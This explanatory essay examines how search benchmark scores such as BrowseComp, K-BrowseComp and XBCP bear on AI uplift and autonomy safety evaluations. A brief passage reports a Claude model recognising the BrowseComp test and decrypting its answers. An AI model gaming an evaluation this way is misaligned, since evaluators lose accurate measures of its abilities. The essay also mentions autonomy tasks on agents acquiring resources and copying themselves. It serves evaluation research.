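# What multilingual and specialist search benchmark scores imply for uplift and autonomy evaluations

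## Search benchmarks, uplift and autonomy tests

A search benchmark is a set of questions with short, checkable answers that an AI agent must find by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. The agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, open pages and decide what to try next. Developers run these benchmarks to compare models, and often publish the percentage scores when they release a new model.

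People who evaluate AI systems for safety look at search benchmark scores because they want to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm (uplift) or do long, consequential work unsupervised (autonomy). A person attempting something dangerous and technical has to gather information first, and an agent working alone has to look up whatever its training left out. A high search score therefore seems to be evidence about risk, though how good that evidence is depends a lot on the benchmark's questions. BrowseComp is the place to start because many of the newer benchmarks are modeled on it.

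### Writing a BrowseComp question

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025. It has 1,266 human-written questions on subjects that include entertainment, science, history, politics and geography. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025), the writer first picks an answer, such as a person or place, and then chooses facts about it that together should fit nothing else. The question lists those facts and asks what they describe.

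One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an actor who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. The question's writer started with the series and only had to read about its cast. The solver's task is much harder because few if any web pages sort television programmes by the actors' fathers' jobs, so no obvious query leads straight to the answer. The solver could list the series of that decade that ended early, look up their casts, read about the actors' families and eliminate candidates one by one. The Tennessee clue hardly narrows the list, and although the clue about the father narrows it a great deal, such facts tend to appear in interviews or obituaries, not cast lists. Once the solver finds a likely series, a few look-ups confirm it, and the marker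 only has to compare two titles.

The writers also screened their questions for difficulty. A second person had to fail to answer each one within ten minutes, and so did ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long online investigations. OpenAI's systems of early 2025 were therefore bound to score low at first, since the questions were chosen partly because those systems got them wrong.

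(There is a loose end in the method as well. The writer knows that the chosen series fits the clues, but has no practical way to check every other series of the decade. A solver who finds a second one that fits gets no credit for it.)

A model takes the test through software called a harness, which gives it search tools, a limit on steps and rules for submitting an answer. Allabadi and colleagues showed how much the harness can affect scores, using a free program called Open Deep Research. The original program had a language model write a single query, opened the top-ranked page and answered from that page. On a test set of sixty BrowseComp questions it got none right, which is not surprising because one question may depend on details of three different actors' lives. Commercial systems from Anthropic and Google also got none right. The researchers then rebuilt the program to split a question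 into smaller ones, search for each, record its findings and decide after every round whether to continue. The new version answered six of the sixty correctly. That is still a poor score on a small sample, but each change helped when the researchers tested it separately.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most systems scored under 10% in OpenAI's first results, according to a summary by Allabadi and colleagues. The best one, which used specialised methods and a lot of computing per question, reached about 50%. Scores rose through the rest of that year. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results, lists 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, a later OpenAI product. Steel.dev's longer list has GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9% in December 2025.

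Those figures are now out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 88.0%. A system card is the long technical document a developer publishes alongside a model. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, and Fable has stricter safeguards. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 91.5%, in a table that also gave 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

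| Date | System | Score | Set-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Most systems in OpenAI's first tests | under 10% | various | Allabadi and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Best system in those tests | about 50% | heavy computing per question | Allabadi and colleagues |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | average of three runs | Wizwand |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | not specified | Steel.dev |
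| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | one agent | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 93.3% | lead agent with helpers | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | four agents in parallel | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | maximum reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | one agent | OpenAI |

In terms of questions, a system at 10% misses about 1,140 of the 1,266, and GPT-6 Astra misses about 108.

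Claude Mythos 5 appears twice in the table, and the two rows differ only in the harness. In the lower-scoring row, a single agent worked through each question with a limit of ten million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In the higher-scoring row, a lead agent could create any number of helper agents and give them parts of the search. This raised the score by 5.3 points, which is more than the gap between single-agent Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Rankings of the leading models by these scores therefore partly reflect differences in their harnesses.

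Extra agents also save time, at least where the searching is hard. In another of Anthropic's set-ups, a fixed team of ten agents finished 2.7 times as fast as one agent and scored 4.2 points higher, though it used more tokens. On the questions that earlier Claude models usually failed, the team cut the total time by a factor of 4.4. The typical easier question took slightly longer than with one agent, because coordinating the team used up the time saved.

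Downloadable models, including small ones, now also achieve high scores. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights (its trained parameters) and run the model where its developer cannot monitor it. Steel.dev also lists a score of 84.0% for AREX-2, a downloadable model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3. That is higher than any 2025 score in the table.

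Some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted its answers.

Anthropic seems to be moving from BrowseComp to other search tests. The agentic search section of its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and DRACO, a set of research tasks, but not BrowseComp. For the next model, the *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a result on *WANDR*, a benchmark in which agents gather large amounts of information, organise it and support it with evidence. Fable 5.2 scored 82.1%, compared with 68.7% for Fable 5.1. The most likely explanation for the change is that BrowseComp is no longer useful for comparing models, because when the leading systems all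 score around 90%, small differences in set-up can affect scores more than differences between the models do.

### Why successors appeared

Saturation is only one reason for writing new benchmarks. BrowseComp is in English, its evidence is mostly text, and Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) complain in *HyperBrowseComp* that its questions tend to resemble trivia. Trivia becomes a worse test of search as models memorise more of it, because they have less need to look up the answers. Researchers have since built Chinese and Korean versions, and Aji and colleagues wrote 423 questions in 13 languages, of which the best of the five models they tried answered under a third correctly. Other new benchmarks cover professional and expert subjects. DRACO, from the search company Perplexity, has a hundred tasks drawn from users' queries in fields that range from finance to medicine. A newspaper puzzle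 and a literature review both involve looking things up, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, and the newer benchmarks exist partly to fill that gap. Safety evaluators are likely to be more tempted to use the new scores than the old ones, because technical searching looks more like the work that worries them.

### Uplift, autonomy, thresholds and proxies

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with existing tools such as web search. Measuring it requires an uplift trial with human participants, in which one group is given the AI system and a comparison group, the internet-only arm, can use the web but no AI models. Graders then mark both groups' work. For example, if the task is to plan the repair of an old church organ, and the plans made with AI average 70 marks out of 100 while the internet-only plans average 60, the uplift is 10 marks.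 It would still be 10 if the AI had written every word of the first group's plans, because the comparison is with what people could have done without AI.

Developers use uplift trials to judge whether a model would really help someone trying to make a weapon. In a trial on chemical risks, Anthropic had seven chemists with PhDs work with a version of Mythos 5 that lacked the usual safeguards, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison group had only three people.

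An autonomy evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out long, consequential tasks without human help. Developers use the results to judge how much harm a model could do if it acted against their wishes, and whether it could take over the work of human researchers. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. The findings of METR, an organisation that tests models independently of their developers, were consistent with this conclusion.

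Evaluators connected browsing with autonomy well before BrowseComp existed. In 2023 Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, which used twelve tasks to study whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Some of the tasks required the agent to find information on the web. The agents of the time could complete only the easiest tasks. Three years later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and added that those abilities are becoming harder to measure.

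Results from both kinds of test help developers decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have committed in advance to apply stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached that threshold, and applied the matching protections as though it had. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework, and released the model with stronger protections against misuse.

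Much of this testing has to avoid the hazardous activity itself, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills. One example is an exercise in Anthropic's June card, which the card calls "beneficial red teaming". Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist outperformed all three pairs with one, in both scientific quality and feasibility. With only six pairs, luck could account for some of that difference. Anthropic nevertheless took the result as the strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise in developing new weapons.

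The June card reports BrowseComp in its chapter on general capabilities, along with coding and mathematics. Its chapter on chemical and biological risk draws on expert red teaming, uplift trials and specialised tests, and lists no general search benchmark among its evaluations. However, participants in the biological exercises generally had a model with web search switched on. Skill at searching may well have contributed to those results, but nobody measured how much.

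An evaluator often has less evidence than Anthropic had. For example, a new model might score 90% on BrowseComp and 40% on a multilingual benchmark, when no one has run an uplift trial on it and the only autonomy results are for its predecessor. The evaluator must then tell the people deciding on its safeguards what, if anything, those two scores show about whether the model has moved closer to a threshold.

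## Stating the claim that a search score is meant to support

If a new model scores 90% on one search benchmark and 40% on another, an evaluator cannot tell whether either score is worrying without knowing what claim it is meant to support. That claim has to be about harm, not just search ability, and it has to say who would use the model, what they would be trying to do and how well they would manage without it. A tool that finds obscure papers adds little for a professor who already knows the literature, but it may add a lot for someone who doesn't know the field's term for what they need.

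### Actor, task and baseline

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI safety laws, has a fairly good example of a claim that specifies the actor, the task and the baseline. For chemical and biological risks, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The framework lists identifying relevant scientific literature as an example for the lowest tier. A high search score doesn't prove that a model has reached the second tier, because it doesn't measure whether the model can help a novice with the steps between finding a paper and making something work.

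The measured improvement can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose people doing a harmless task find what they need 60% of the time with 2021 tools, 85% with last year's model and 90% with the new one. The new model's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than that of the 2021 tools, but only 5 points higher than that of last year's model. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures what AI as a whole has added, while the second measures what this release adds.

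OpenAI's tier does not give a success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's main safety policy, criticizes a similar threshold in that policy for leaving it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A complete claim is worth writing down because it could turn out to be wrong. For the church organ in the previous section, it might be that 4% of amateur woodworkers can restore a small organ within six months using ordinary web search, and that at least 8% could do it with the model.

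Some claims concern only access to information. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early study with 100 participants, aimed to measure whether models increased access to dangerous information compared with the internet. A search score bears more directly on that kind of claim than on tier 2.

An autonomy claim is about what the model itself can do, so there is no unaided person to compare it with. The evaluator instead has to name the job, the amount of supervision and the standard of success.

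### From finding to doing

A harmful project that depends on technical knowledge has, very roughly, four steps. The actor finds information, judges which of it is correct and relevant, combines it into a plan and carries out the plan. For the organ, finding means locating the builder's drawings and the notes from the last repair. Judging includes noticing that one of the drawings shows a different instrument. Combining means working out an order of work that suits this organ, and carrying out the plan means working with leather, glue and several hundred pipes. Much of this last step depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

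If every step is necessary, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = p(find) × p(judge) × p(combine) × p(carry out)

Each probability after the first is the chance of completing that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of product for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Michael Kremer's O-ring model in economics is closely related. Joshua Gans explains in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* that, in this model, one poorly performed task reduces the value of the whole effort.

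A scenario can be divided into more or fewer than four steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses how finely to divide one. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But experts who estimate small steps may each imagine a different way of doing them, so the product of their estimates may not describe any route that a real person could take.

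A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that an agent answers correctly, so it can't be put straight into the formula as p(find), which is the share of people who would get hold of what they need for one particular task. BrowseComp questions also involve some judging and combining, since the agent has to check candidates against several clues. Murray, Barrett and colleagues get from benchmarks to probabilities by asking experts how likely an actor would be to get through a step, given the hardest task the model could reliably do. They use only benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, and they prefer a few substantial tasks to many small questions, so BrowseComp would now fail both criteria.

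### What better searching can add by itself

Uplift in success rates can be a difference or a ratio:

difference = P(success with model) − P(success without)

ratio = P(success with model) / P(success without)

Now suppose that the model improves finding and nothing else. Let L be the combined probability of the three later steps, the same with and without the model. Then

ratio = [p(find with model) × L] / [p(find without) × L] = p(find with model) / p(find without)

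A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / p(find without). L cancels out of the ratio, but the difference is L times the increase in p(find).

In the organ example, suppose 60% of amateurs find the documents they need with ordinary search, 90% find them with the model, and 7% of those who find them complete the later steps. The model then raises the overall success rate from 4.2% to 6.3%. That is a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 2.1 percentage points, or 21 more working organs for every thousand people who try. Even perfect search would raise the success rate only to 7%, which is 1.67 times the rate with ordinary search.

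By contrast, someone who wants to make a violin can easily find plans and instructions. If 95% of beginners can already find good ones, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.05. Most first violins fail during construction, so even a search agent with a perfect score on every benchmark would barely change how many succeed.

(The 7% is invented, of course. For real threats the corresponding figures are guesses, and OpenAI concedes in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would get to a weapon.)

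*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, a medical statistics paper by Chao, Wu and colleagues, describes a more general version of this ceiling. If 10% of a comparison group has some outcome, no other group can have it more than ten times as often, and at 50% the limit is two. For the organ, the general limit is about 24, since only 4.2% succeed without the model. The limit of 1.67 is lower because it allows for improvement in only one step. Chao and colleagues also show that the error range around a ratio can extend past what is possible. In one of their invented trials, all 18 people in one group have the outcome and 7 of 18 in the other do. The ratio is 2.57, the maximum, yet the standard formula gives a range that goes up to 4.59.

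They recommend reporting differences along with ratios. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, illustrates why in its handbook. A rise of two percentage points could take a rate from 58% to 60%, which may hardly matter, or from 1% to 3%, which triples it. For rare and catastrophic outcomes, the ratio is usually more alarming than the difference, and readers can't work out the difference from the ratio unless the evaluator also gives the baseline.

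### When the later steps change too

The weakest assumption is that the success rate of the later steps stays the same. Somebody who finds the builder's own drawings rather than a vague description on a forum will probably make a better plan and fewer mistakes. They may also have more time for the later steps. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks that all affect the quality of the result. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. If the model raises finding to 90% and also doubles the success rate of the later steps to 14%, the organ ratio is 3, well above the supposed limit of 1.67. That limit applies only to better searching, and a model that searches well can usually do other things too.

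Current agents usually do more than search. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the gains from automation depend on whether the steps AI can do are adjacent, as well as on how many there are. Finding, judging and combining are adjacent steps, so an agent can do all three in one run and hand over a finished plan, though the amateur still has to glue the leather.

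The error can also go the other way. People who can find the drawings unaided may be better restorers in general than those who need the model. Suppose that, out of a hundred amateurs, the sixty who would have found the drawings anyway still have a 7% chance of completing the later steps, but the thirty who find them only with the model's help have a 3% chance. Overall success is then 5.1%, and the ratio falls to 1.21. The ratio could fall below 1 if the model often supplied a convincing drawing of the wrong organ.

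An amateur who has the right drawings can also attempt the work several times. With ten independent attempts, the success rates become 31% and 46%, so the ratio is still 1.5 but the difference has grown from two percentage points to fifteen. Repeated searching reduces the model's advantage because it raises the baseline. Three independent searches with a 60% chance each would find the drawings 94% of the time without any model, so the ratio could be at most 1.07. A trial that gives its internet-only arm a single afternoon may therefore make a model appear far more useful than it would be to someone with a month to spare.

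| Organ example | Without model | With model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only finding improves | 4.2% | 6.3% | 2.1 points | 1.50 |
| Later steps also double, to 14% | 4.2% | 12.6% | 8.4 points | 3.00 |
| Extra finders are less skilled | 4.2% | 5.1% | 0.9 points | 1.21 |
| Ten attempts at the later steps | 31% | 46% | 15 points | 1.50 |

All of these are success rates per person, but easier search may also change how many people try. If a hundred amateurs take on organs without the model, about four succeed. If the model attracts three hundred, at the 6.3% rate, about nineteen do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues separate the two effects in their cyberattack models. Their "efficacy uplift" is the ratio of success probabilities, and their "volume uplift" is the ratio of total attempts, counting both the number of actors and how often each one tries. Across nine scenarios, they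 found no single factor that consistently drove the increase in estimated harm. However, most of their estimates came from a language model playing various security experts. Nine human experts also estimated only one of the scenarios, and they expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Sometimes a model only saves time. If the same people restore the same number of organs with the model but each spends a month less in the archives, the uplift in success rates is zero, so a claim about the model's benefit has to mention speed.

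### The harmful capability uplift proposal

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want harmful capability uplift to become a standard safety measure. They define it as a ratio, U, which is people's performance with an AI system divided by performance with ordinary tools. A U of 1 means that the AI added nothing. They also want every study to include a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone, so that researchers can tell whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. A search benchmark resembles that third condition for part of the task, but it does not measure performance in the other two.

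Under the proposal, researchers would recruit enough participants to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a U of 5. If the model only improves finding, U can reach 5 only when people without the model find what they need at most a fifth of the time. A trial planned around a U of 5 could easily miss the organ's U of 1.5, and whether that matters depends on how much harm one extra success would do.

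When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and they want such cases to get the closest scrutiny. In small trials, it will often be a false alarm. Suppose an organ trial has twenty amateurs in each arm, with true success rates of 4.2% with the internet only and 6.3% with the model. In about three such trials out of ten, nobody in the internet-only arm will succeed and at least one person in the other arm will, making U infinite even though the true ratio is 1.5. Cochrane describes the usual correction, which adds half a person to each cell of the results table. With three successes out of twenty against none, the corrected ratio is 7, but that figure depends heavily on the added halves. The difference in success rates is 15 percentage points and can be calculated without a correction.

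The proposal comes closest to using search scores in its forecasting method. Researchers would run uplift trials on several models, fit a formula that predicts U from the models' benchmark scores, and use it to estimate U for new models without a trial each time. A search benchmark could be one of the predictors. This seems the right way to find out whether search scores predict uplift, but there is very little data to fit the formula to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations, and only five give a ratio, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5.

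The trials would also use proxy tasks, and the suggested standard for those is loose. The proposal's main text suggests that results on a proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, but the appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6%.

### Three kinds of assessment

Developers do not run an uplift trial for every claim. The industry body Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, and search scores are more useful in some than in others.

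A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse on the relevant benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is probably no more dangerous. Search scores can help support this inference if both models used the same harness. The argument works best for models well behind the leaders. Near the top of BrowseComp, a lead of one or two points is no basis for a conclusion about risk, because giving Claude Mythos 5 some helper agents raised its score by five points.

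In a bottleneck assessment, the developer asks experts which missing ability holds people back, then tests whether the model can supply it. If finding information is the bottleneck, a model that still searches badly after a serious effort to get its best performance doesn't remove it. A model that searches well does, but there may be other obstacles. The experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. If the task were playing the violin, for example, a search test would measure something that hardly holds anyone back. The Forum also points out that people can combine models with different strengths, and that a model that fails today may pass when better tools come out.

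A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of a scenario from beginning to end, with proxy tasks in place of the dangerous parts. Uplift trials on long tasks are one example. They measure several steps together, so the evaluator has fewer probabilities to guess. However, they are expensive and have small samples, and the organisers remove some of the difficulties a real actor would face, for example by supplying a clear goal, a laboratory and materials. To estimate risk from the results, the Forum suggests combining them with the number of potential actors, how likely those actors are to pursue harm and how likely they are to succeed in real conditions.

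### Capability as one part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two security researchers at Cisco, had made a similar argument about cyber evaluations in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They start from the usual division of risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will happen and estimating its consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and covers part of the second step by testing whether the model can do the task at all. It doesn't measure whether attackers would bother to use the model, which depends on matters such as cost and ease of use, or how much damage would follow.

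Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails and ChatGPT had been released in late 2022. A separate monitoring group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Writing the emails was probably not what limited the scammers, which in the formula means that the probability for that step was already close to 1. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools, and two years of figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

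Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of the time on a hundred realistic requests for technical help. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests, and the best model answered 55% correctly. The researchers nevertheless rated this kind of misuse a moderate risk, because it sped up known techniques without enabling a complete beginner to carry out an attack.

That rating is out of date now that GPT-6 Astra has met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. The argument about adoption and damage still holds, but it is less reassuring because when a model can do more of the steps in an attack, fewer steps remain that could stop the attacker.

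Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection to their position that broad capability testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up. They agree that frameworks like theirs miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection seems stronger than the reply for search benchmarks. The tests cost little compared with a human trial, and a sudden jump in scores is a good reason to check whether the model has also become better at judging and combining what it finds.

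## Interpreting scores on foreign-language searches

A sudden jump in a search score is a useful warning only if the evaluator can tell what improved. That is harder with multilingual benchmarks, because more than one part of a search can be in a foreign language. Suppose someone in Lisbon is restoring an organ by a German builder and asks an agent about the instrument in Portuguese. The builder's notes are in German, on a small parish archive's website that search engines cover poorly. The agent could fail because it handles Portuguese questions poorly, because it misreads the German notes, or because none of its queries brings up the archive's page.

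So a multilingual score can depend on the language of the question, the language of the evidence and the part of the web where the evidence is found. That last factor includes which sites people use, how they spell names and how well search engines cover that part of the web. Most benchmarks change all three factors at once, so a score like the 40% in the evaluator's example doesn't show which of them caused the difficulty.

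### Questions written for another web

The Chinese benchmark *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) appeared within weeks of BrowseComp. Ten people with postgraduate degrees wrote new questions in Chinese, starting from the answers as BrowseComp's writers had. Zhou, Leon and colleagues chose not to translate the English questions because, they argue, translated questions often sound unnatural and some become simple keyword searches. The Chinese web also has no close equivalent of the sites that English searches tend to go through, such as IMDb. One question asks for a style of painting that, according to legend, a famous artist created after drinking, and that a province listed as cultural heritage between 2010 and 2015.

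The writers tried each question on Baidu, Bing and Google and revised it if the answer appeared on the first page of results. Later, several AI agents attempted the questions, and the writers checked whether any of their answers fitted the clues as well as the intended one. This check removed 115 of the 404 remaining questions, so unintended second answers seem to be common in puzzles of this kind. The final 289 questions are mostly about culture and places. Film and television is the largest topic, and only seven questions concern academic papers. OpenAI's Deep Research did best, at 42.9%, while many models scored under 10%. One OpenAI model with no web access got 29.1%. All of these systems are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

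*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach to Korean, with 300 questions that people wrote and native speakers checked. Of these, 109 are about entertainment and media, and 48 are about transport, places and regions. The answer to one is the fourth track on a 2025 album, a song with a five-character title and lyrics that contain the Korean for "it's okay" seven times. The writers could use only free, public web text, which ruled out downloaded files and images. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45.67%, and the next three models each scored about 30%. An AI agent wrote a separate set of 100 questions, targeting mistakes that models had made on the human-written ones. GPT-5.5 answered 26% of the agent's questions correctly.

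Aji and colleagues also had fluent speakers write HyperBrowseComp's questions without starting from English ones. Economics and business is the largest topic, at 18.9%, followed by media and entertainment at 15.8%. Nearly two-thirds of the questions need something other than text, most often a video. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 31.68%. For 244 of the 423 questions, none of the five models found the correct answer using its developer's own search tools.

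Hardly any of the difficulty in one of the German questions comes from the language. The question starts from a YouTube video in which someone playing a truck-driving game complains that the developers got a pavement wrong. The solver has to find the real street, notice a bank there and look up in the bank's 2010 pay report which division had the second-highest operating profit. The expected answer, "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank", is in English.

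XBCP is the exception among these benchmarks because only the language of the evidence changes. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions in English and translates the documents that contain the evidence.

| Benchmark | Questions | Evidence | Where the evidence sits | Number of questions | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | Chinese | Chinese | live web, mostly Chinese sites | 289 | 42.9% |
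| K-BrowseComp | Korean | Korean | live web, mostly Korean sites | 300 | 45.67% |
| HyperBrowseComp | 13 languages | mostly the question's language | live web | 423 | 31.68% |
| XBCP | English | 12 languages, including English | fixed collection | 830 | 48.80% |

### GPT-5.5 in English and Korean

Lee and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's score of 45.67% with its published BrowseComp score of 84.4% and call the difference a substantial drop. Those 39 points don't isolate the effect of searching in Korean, because the two tests have no questions in common. Counting the words in a song's lyrics, for example, may be harder than identifying a television series, whatever the language.

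The harnesses probably differed too. On K-BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 could make up to ten searches per question through a Perplexity search service. That is a tight limit for a puzzle with at least four steps or clues, and GPT-5.5 used an average of 9.2 searches on the questions it got wrong. Lee and colleagues quote the 84.4% on BrowseComp without its settings, but developers usually allow their models far more searching when they run that benchmark. BrowseComp's leaked answers may also have raised the English score.

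DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a published BrowseComp score of 83.4%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but it scored only 30.00% on K-BrowseComp. A fixed penalty for Korean would have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. Either DeepSeek's model is worse than GPT-5.5 at Korean searches, or its BrowseComp set-up helped it more than GPT-5.5's did, and we can't tell which from these scores. Knowing Korean is not enough to do well, since the best model from a Korean developer scored 10.33%.

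Running GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp with the same ten searches would show how much of the gap comes from the harness. Isolating the effect of language would also require asking the same questions in both languages.

HyperBrowseComp scores can't be used to rank languages against each other, because each language has its own questions. Models failed most often on the German and Indonesian questions, but the German writers may have written harder ones. Reviewers could also ask for a harder question, and they did so more as the group learned what the models failed on, so the standard may have shifted during writing. The samples are also small, averaging about 33 questions per language. At that size, a score of 30% has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way. In a small trial, native speakers found the Indonesian questions much easier than the Thai ones, while Gemini did equally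 badly on both.

### Changing only the question's language

*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on the live web with 52 questions, each written in parallel English and Portuguese versions, and marked the answers against checklists. One question requested a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. When the models did their own searching, without helper agents, eight scored higher in Portuguese and six in English. Most of the differences were small, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about seven points lower in Portuguese. An agent can translate a Portuguese question and search in English, so these results are only weak evidence about how well the models handle Portuguese sources.

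*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks that each need at least two languages and for which English sources alone should not be enough. The researchers built them around people, places and things for which Wikidata, a public database of facts, has names only in certain languages. In one task, a church has a usable name only in French and a person only in Serbian, and the solver has to trace both to find the town they share. The researchers gave each task to ten models in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected with one of the clues. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 69.7%. Switching from English to the third language changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, but individual models varied more, and one had an 11.5-point gap between its best and worst languages.

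The types of errors agents make are more informative than their average scores. Of the errors that Zeng and colleagues could classify, only about 6% came from agents that stayed in the question's language or got stuck in English. In 22%, the agent switched to an unhelpful language, and in 38%, it tried some of the necessary languages but stopped before trying them all. Current agents evidently do search in other languages, but they have trouble working out which ones to use.

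### How XBCP works

XBCP is short for Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus. Its English parent, BrowseComp-Plus, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so every agent searches the same material. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark by giving an OpenAI model BrowseComp's questions and answers and having it look for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. This process produced full evidence for 830 of the 1,266 questions, with about six documents for each.

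A collection that contained only evidence would be too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added distractors, pages on related subjects that don't supply the evidence. They had a model split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and kept the results. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. An agent searches it through a retriever, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents.

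Lu and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence into 11 languages, leaving a share in English for comparison. Seven of the 11 have a lot of text online (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish) and four have much less (Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu). In the cross-lingual version, all the evidence for a question is in one language, so the cast list and the actors' interviews for a television question might all be in Korean. In the multilingual version, each document's language is picked at random, so one question may need both Korean and Zulu pages. Bilingual experts checked 200 translations in each language and gave average marks above 4 out of 5 throughout, with the lowest accuracy marks for Zulu and Yoruba.

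The strongest of the four agents in the main tests was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With its better retriever it answered 64.70% of the questions when the evidence was in English, 48.80% in the multilingual version and 42.29% in the cross-lingual one. The questions were the same each time, and so were the answers, so this fall is much better evidence of a language effect than the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores. (Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop is large and every agent shows one.)

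### Finding and reading

An agent can lose marks on translated evidence because it doesn't find the documents or because it doesn't understand them. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues also tested three of the agents with oracle retrieval, a condition in which the agent is handed all the documents it needs and has only to read them and reason. Here are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, using the cross-lingual version:

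| GPT-OSS-120B | English evidence | Translated evidence | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with search | 38.07% | 15.18% | 40% |
| Evidence documents that its searches returned | 48.19% | 28.85% | 60% |
| Correct answers, with all evidence supplied | 94.70% | 85.28% | 90% |

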